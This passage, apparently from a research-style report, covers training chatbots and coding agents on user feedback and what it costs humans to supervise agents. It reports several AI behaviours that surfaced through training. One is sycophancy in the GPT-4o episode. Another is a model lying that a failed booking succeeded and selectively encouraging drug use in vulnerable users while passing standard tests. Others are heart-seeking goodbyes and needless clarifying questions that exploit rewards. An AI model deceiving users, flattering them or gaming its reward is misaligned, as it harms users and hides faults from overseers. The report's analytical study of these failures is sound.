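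The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are among the things its A/B tests measure. A good result on those ratings would show that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

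### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

The two accounts establish what OpenAI changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead, but OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an inference. Its "early assessment" is that the changes "may have played a part" in combination, and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives a measured rate of sycophancy or describes a version trained without the thumbs reward for comparison, so an outsider can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

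Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern testing. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. For training, it promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. It also said users would get more control, for instance by choosing among several default personalities.

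### Simulated users whom a model could exploit

Several months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment in training a model on users' approval. Language models played all the users and supplied the approval or disapproval. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, with KTO, a method that learns from responses individually labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of responses. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times.

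Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted it to. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and rated the claim highly. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that most users were sensible and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Short character descriptions hinted at which group a user belonged to, for example by implying that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

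Training can favour harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose sound advice earns approval from half of all users, and harmful encouragement earns it from 90% of the susceptible ones and 10% of the rest. A model that gives everybody sound advice has an approval rate of 50%, and one that gives everybody harmful encouragement has 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users has 50.8%. The gain over sound advice is only 0.8 percentage points, but the other users' ratings don't fall, so training favours this behaviour whenever the model can tell the groups apart.

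Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- *Adding safety data* to each round of training did little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- *Filtering* worked better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

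Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. A test can't show how a model treats the people it has learned to target unless the test includes conversations with them.

It is unknown how often this would happen with real users. The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it, and they call one of their four scenarios unrealistic. The same result would require only a few real people to reward harmful answers, which seems a modest assumption, but the experiment can't show how many would do so or how consistently. Real users would also rate answers far less often.

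### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted heart reactions. Training for all three also used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. The team randomly assigned real users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. All the figures come from Meta itself.

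| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that these gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. It may be too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

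The last row shows reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The trained models therefore steered conversations toward an ending and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, particularly when the user's prompt was unclear. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

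Han and colleagues claim that heart reactions rose by up to 28% while the model maintained helpfulness and safety, but the version with that gain also lost the most helpfulness. They report the loss as 16%, which means little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 in the score means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not drastic loss.

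Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy the product may both leave hearts and return, and Meta reports no such figures for the versions it trained. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

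### Cursor's coding agent

A programmer's reactions depend more on the quality of the work, because she has to work with the code afterwards. Cursor reports that in an A/B test of its agent, Composer, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

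Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Those examples had no effect on training, while ordinary failures received a negative reward and became less likely. Invalid calls therefore became more common on tasks where the agent would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so an agent that asked a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit avoided any penalty. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never favoured editing over asking another question, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

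Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than on a benchmark, because people who are trying to get something done are less likely to accept a bad result. That is plausible for code that doesn't run. But monitoring, rather than users, revealed the needless questions, and the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it.

### Keeping approval in proportion

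Meta's experiment suggests a low weight on approval, but another team can't assume that Meta's figure of 0.1 would suit its own system. The average predicted chance of a heart rose from 0.022 for the baseline to 0.029 for the aggressive version. If the weights multiplied the raw scores, hearts would have added about 0.002 to the total while the drop in helpfulness took away 0.175. Training to raise that total would not have produced this result, so the weights evidently worked in some other way. Meta trained on each reward with its own set of prompts, so a weight probably affected how much each set counted. Another team can still copy the method of training several versions with different weights and measuring what each one loses.

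Making the reward for a predicted heart conditional can be safer than weighting it. Han and colleagues suggest giving that reward only if the helpfulness model also scores the answer highly. A premature goodbye would then earn no reward, however many hearts it attracted.

Jin and colleagues similarly discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training on users' complaints improved results on tests based on real users' requests by 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 points without it. The reward model came from elsewhere, so the success depended heavily on judgements that these users had not made.

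Ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time, but the users' complaints contributed less than this result suggests. An AI judge also compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's. The original model won 32.5% of these comparisons, a model trained on answers rewritten without the user's complaint won 46.3%, and the model trained on answers rewritten with it won 52.0%. About 70% of the improvement in win rate therefore didn't require the complaints. The team trained on stored conversations rather than in a live product, so the users never reacted to the new model.

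Before each release, Cursor runs the new version of Composer through coding tests and deploys it only if there is no significant regression. These tests can catch a model that has learned to please users at the expense of working code, because the results don't depend on users' reactions. Across ten earlier models, the scores from Meta's heart predictor correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts online. But the predictor forecasts little besides hearts, so it can't by itself catch a model that pleases users at the expense of other qualities. Han and colleagues recommend using it only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

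Companies could also wait longer before counting a reaction. An edit that is still in the code after some time is better evidence than a click, and OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning. But a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for months. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work in which training for distant outcomes makes manipulation more likely. Their own experiments, with conversations of up to ten turns, were inconclusive because the training was too unstable.

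## Records of agents at work and the cost of supervising them

Companies that sell coding agents log user reactions they can train on, but also how people supervise an agent while it works, including when they interrupt it and how long it waits for an answer. These records cover far more real work than any experiment and allow a rough estimate of what supervision costs.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

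In Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

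Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if people watched no more closely. Someone who has switched approvals off can't refuse a bad command before it runs, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

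The most experienced users may differ from the rest in more than experience. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action.

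People can intervene less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes.

These figures date from before August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Even these enthusiastic customers still make some decisions themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each action by hand when the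 agent works on live infrastructure.

### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission requests as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, though it adds that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone doesn't measure how carefully people read the requests, because it also depends on how many requests deserve refusal.

If a share $d$ of requests deserves refusal, people catch a share $c$ of those, and nobody refuses a good request, then the refusal rate is

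$$c \times d = 0.03$$

If $d = 3\%$ of requests are bad, people are catching all of them; if $d = 6\%$, they are catching half, and if $d = 20\%$, only 15%. The log shows only the product of $d$ and the catch rate, so it can't be used alone to determine either one.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands blocked 13.6% of them, which gives one estimate of $c$. With that value, the formula makes $d$ about 22%, which seems an implausibly high share of ordinary requests to be dangerous. Programmers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were. Many refusals also probably have nothing to do with danger, for instance when the user has thought of a better approach. Likewise, some of the 39% of plans that users reject may be safe but not what the user wanted.

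Users also influence which requests they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If people mostly write rules for commands they always approve, the requests they still see are the more doubtful ones, and the 97% figure understates how much they allow.

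A rule can also permit much more than its author intended. A programmer tired of approving the same Python script might allow every Python command, which lets the agent delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like this one, which it considers essentially equivalent. A log of approvals does not record the actions that such rules allow.

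### One person and several agents

Supervising several agents at once is still uncommon outside AI companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied a week of records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. They counted agents as running at once if the agents worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, compared with only 10.7% of users within it. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

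These are peak numbers, so someone who ran five agents for one minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week. Total running time is a better measure of the load. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, agents had recently been running for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock or nine working an eight-hour day. Nobody can follow nine agents step by step, so these employees must be checking results or waiting for the agents to ask for input.

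Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports a similar pattern for Claude Code. Over 30 days, 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time, and 4.7% reached four or more. Those who ran several agents spent most of their time running just one. The data don't show whether the agents were working on the same project, which probably affects how hard it is to switch between them.

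According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Nathan Wilmers and colleagues at Anthropic found that by August 2026, the agents that the company's employees directed were accumulating six hours of work for every human hour. The calculation assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. At 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8. It also adds up the time of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, so ten subagents running for an hour count as ten hours. The ratio therefore measures activity rather than how much useful work the agents did.

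Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for new instructions. In some cases the supervisor was probably busy with other agents, the problem that Wang and colleagues' model of shared attention addresses. But the log would look much the same if she had gone to lunch or finished and left the window open.

Other figures from the study also suggest that attention has become scarce at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents to a staff survey that April said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing agents. Press accounts differ on how long non-technical employees would need to read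 everything their agents write. Infobae gives more than half a working day per week, while Diario TI gives more than half the week.

Longer tasks still tend to need human help. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had intervened in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks by OpenAI's research agents. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often people stepped in and the task failed anyway. It also doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of repairs.

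### Correcting an agent's objective while it runs

People can also supervise an agent by changing its instructions between steps. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta did this with an agent that improved a search ranking model. The model chooses which suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before they type. In each round, the agent proposed a change to the model, wrote the code, trained the new version and kept the change if the model's score on held-out data improved by enough. It did not wait for approval of each experiment. Engineers steered it by editing the material it read before each round, so a correction took effect in the next round without stopping the work.

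One correction concerned the score itself. The first version of the agent tried to improve a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. That measure gave too much weight to easy cases, in which people were clearly heading for one particular result, and gains on it did not reliably carry over to real users. In the second version, the engineers replaced it with

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.3 \times \text{click error} + 0.7 \times \text{downstream error}$$

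where the downstream error concerns what people do after clicking, and lower is better. In earlier experiments, better predictions of this later behaviour had matched real-world gains more closely than better predictions of clicks. Over the main campaign, the click error fell by 0.0110 and the downstream error by 0.0273, so the total fell by 0.0224. About 85% of that came from the downstream term.

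The agent could not have discovered this fault from its own experiments, because they measured success by the faulty score. Finding it required people who could compare the score with live tests on users, which the agent did not run.

Other corrections saved effort:

- After the first version had failed eight times in a row to improve the training algorithm's settings, the engineers put that approach on a list of things that didn't work and redirected the agent to the model's structure.
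- When progress stalled, they suggested specific ideas to try.
- They shortened the warm-up phase of training from 300,000 steps to 200,000, so that the new versions would remain practical to deploy.

The second version kept 325 of 1,097 changes (29.6%), while the first kept 10 of 64 (15.6%) on the same ranking model. Li and colleagues note that this was not a controlled comparison, because the score and the search budget also changed.

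Many of the accepted changes may also have been useless. To be accepted, a change had to beat a control run from the same round by 0.0005, a threshold based on the average difference between past control runs. If these differences are normally distributed, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The live test is much better evidence. The final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.38%).

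It also made the suggestions slower to appear. The agent's score didn't measure speed, so the agent had no reason to avoid or report the delay. Meta's team had to decide whether the extra searches were worth the delay, and launched the model.

### The price of a judgement

In training, a team usually pays for human judgement by the label. In their comparison of AI and human raters, Harrison Lee and colleagues estimated that one human comparison cost about \$0.67, based on a Google Cloud price of about \$0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a Reddit post and two summaries of it. They estimated that an AI label from GPT-4 cost about \$0.06.

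At \$0.67 each, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used would cost about \$43,000. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving in labels with a simulated rater. The same saving would cut the cost of 200,000 comparisons from \$134,000 to \$13,400. These sums exclude the time researchers spend managing raters, which was considerable in Stiennon and colleagues' project.

Experts cost far more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American doctors in May 2024 at \$239,200 a year or more, which is at least \$115 an hour. Ten minutes of a doctor's time costs about as much as 29 ordinary comparisons, which is why reusable rubrics like those in *HealthBench* are appealing.

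Supervision costs money every time the agent works. The Bureau's median wage for software developers was about \$64 an hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that the agent takes an average of around 10 actions and writes 2,400 words per prompt. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's review *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019). At that speed, reading everything would take a developer 10 minutes per prompt and cost nearly \$11. A typical session has about four prompts, which would take 40 minutes and cost \$43. Code probably takes longer to read than prose.

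Few people are likely to read that much. In the same analysis, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Leaving the details to the agent saves most of the reading, but mistakes in them may go unnoticed.

### A budget for one day of approvals

Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. The table shows the time needed to review 100 requests at three speeds from experiments described earlier. The fastest is the average in Yan's study, where people reviewed 18 actions in 142 seconds. The other two are median times from Hossain and colleagues' study, one for a short description of the action and one for a summary of its consequences. The last row assumes that the programmer refuses 3 of the 100 requests, as Claude Code's users do on average.

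| | Quick review | Short description | Summary of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 7.9 s | 16.3 s | 33.2 s |
| Time per day | 13 min | 27 min | 55 min |
| Wages per day | \$14 | \$29 | \$59 |
| Wages per refusal | \$4.70 | \$9.70 | \$20 |

At the middle speed, approvals pay for themselves if each refusal prevents an average of \$9.70 in damage, or about nine minutes of rework. Most refusals may prevent much less, but one avoided loss of \$50,000 in every 5,000 refusals would be enough. A team of 100 programmers would make that many refusals in about 17 working days, so its approvals would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every few weeks.

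The budget also gives a way to compare single commands with whole plans. At the middle speed, a programmer spends about nine minutes on approvals for each request she refuses. Because users reject 39% of plans, she could spend three and a half minutes on each plan and use no more time per rejection. A plan can therefore take much longer to review than a command without being a worse use of her time, though this assumes that rejecting a plan is as valuable as refusing a command.

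Approvals are expensive compared with labels because each one applies to a single action. If they cost employers \$29 a day for each of 1,000 programmers, the total after two days would be \$58,000. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons cost \$43,000, and the models trained on them could then write any number of summaries.

The table also leaves out employers' non-wage expenses and the time a programmer needs to get back to what she was doing after each prompt. If she needed 30 seconds each time, the 27 minutes would become 77.

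Supervision's share of the total cost varies greatly between projects. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimates that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking agent. At that share, halving the cost of oversight would save at least 35% of these costs, compared with at most 15% from halving everything else.

By contrast, the agent in the Meta project used about 360,000 GPU-hours over 31 days. At an assumed price of \$2 per hour, that is \$720,000. An engineer working on the project full-time for those 31 days would have cost about \$11,000 at the median wage. Meta pays well above the median, but even five times that amount would be less than a tenth of the computing bill. Saving money on human attention in such a project would be a false economy, because a badly chosen score could waste the entire \$720,000.

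### What would have happened without the person

To know whether supervision is worth its cost, a company needs to compare the results with what would have happened without supervision. It can't make that comparison from a log, because a refused command never runs and the log may not include the consequences of an approved one. In its analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic judges success from the transcript, for instance by whether the tests passed, and states that it does not observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code.

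That analysis offers a hint that the user's expertise matters. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with a novice, after adjusting for the type and estimated value of the task. However, an AI model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that were used to determine success, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well may therefore have made its user look more expert.

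Comparing supervised and unsupervised sessions is also hard. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the announcement doesn't give the share of each kind of session that was flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the rate of such harm found among all sessions would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, which would make auto mode look slightly worse. Users also choose their mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work.

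Estimates of the time that agents save have a similar gap. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time a person spent on it with AI. It measures the time spent with AI by counting every 10-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. This avoids counting the same 10 minutes four times when someone writes to four agents within one window. But if she then spends half an hour reading their work without typing, that time isn't counted, and the agents appear to save more time than they did. The time without AI is also an estimate, because nobody did the same task without the agent.

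To get closer to an answer, a company could run a random sample of refused commands in a disposable copy of the project and measure the damage. Doing the same with approved commands would show how many harmful ones people let through. Together, the results would give the missing factors behind the 97%, at least for damage that shows up in a copy. Actions such as emailing a customer or paying a supplier would need a different test.
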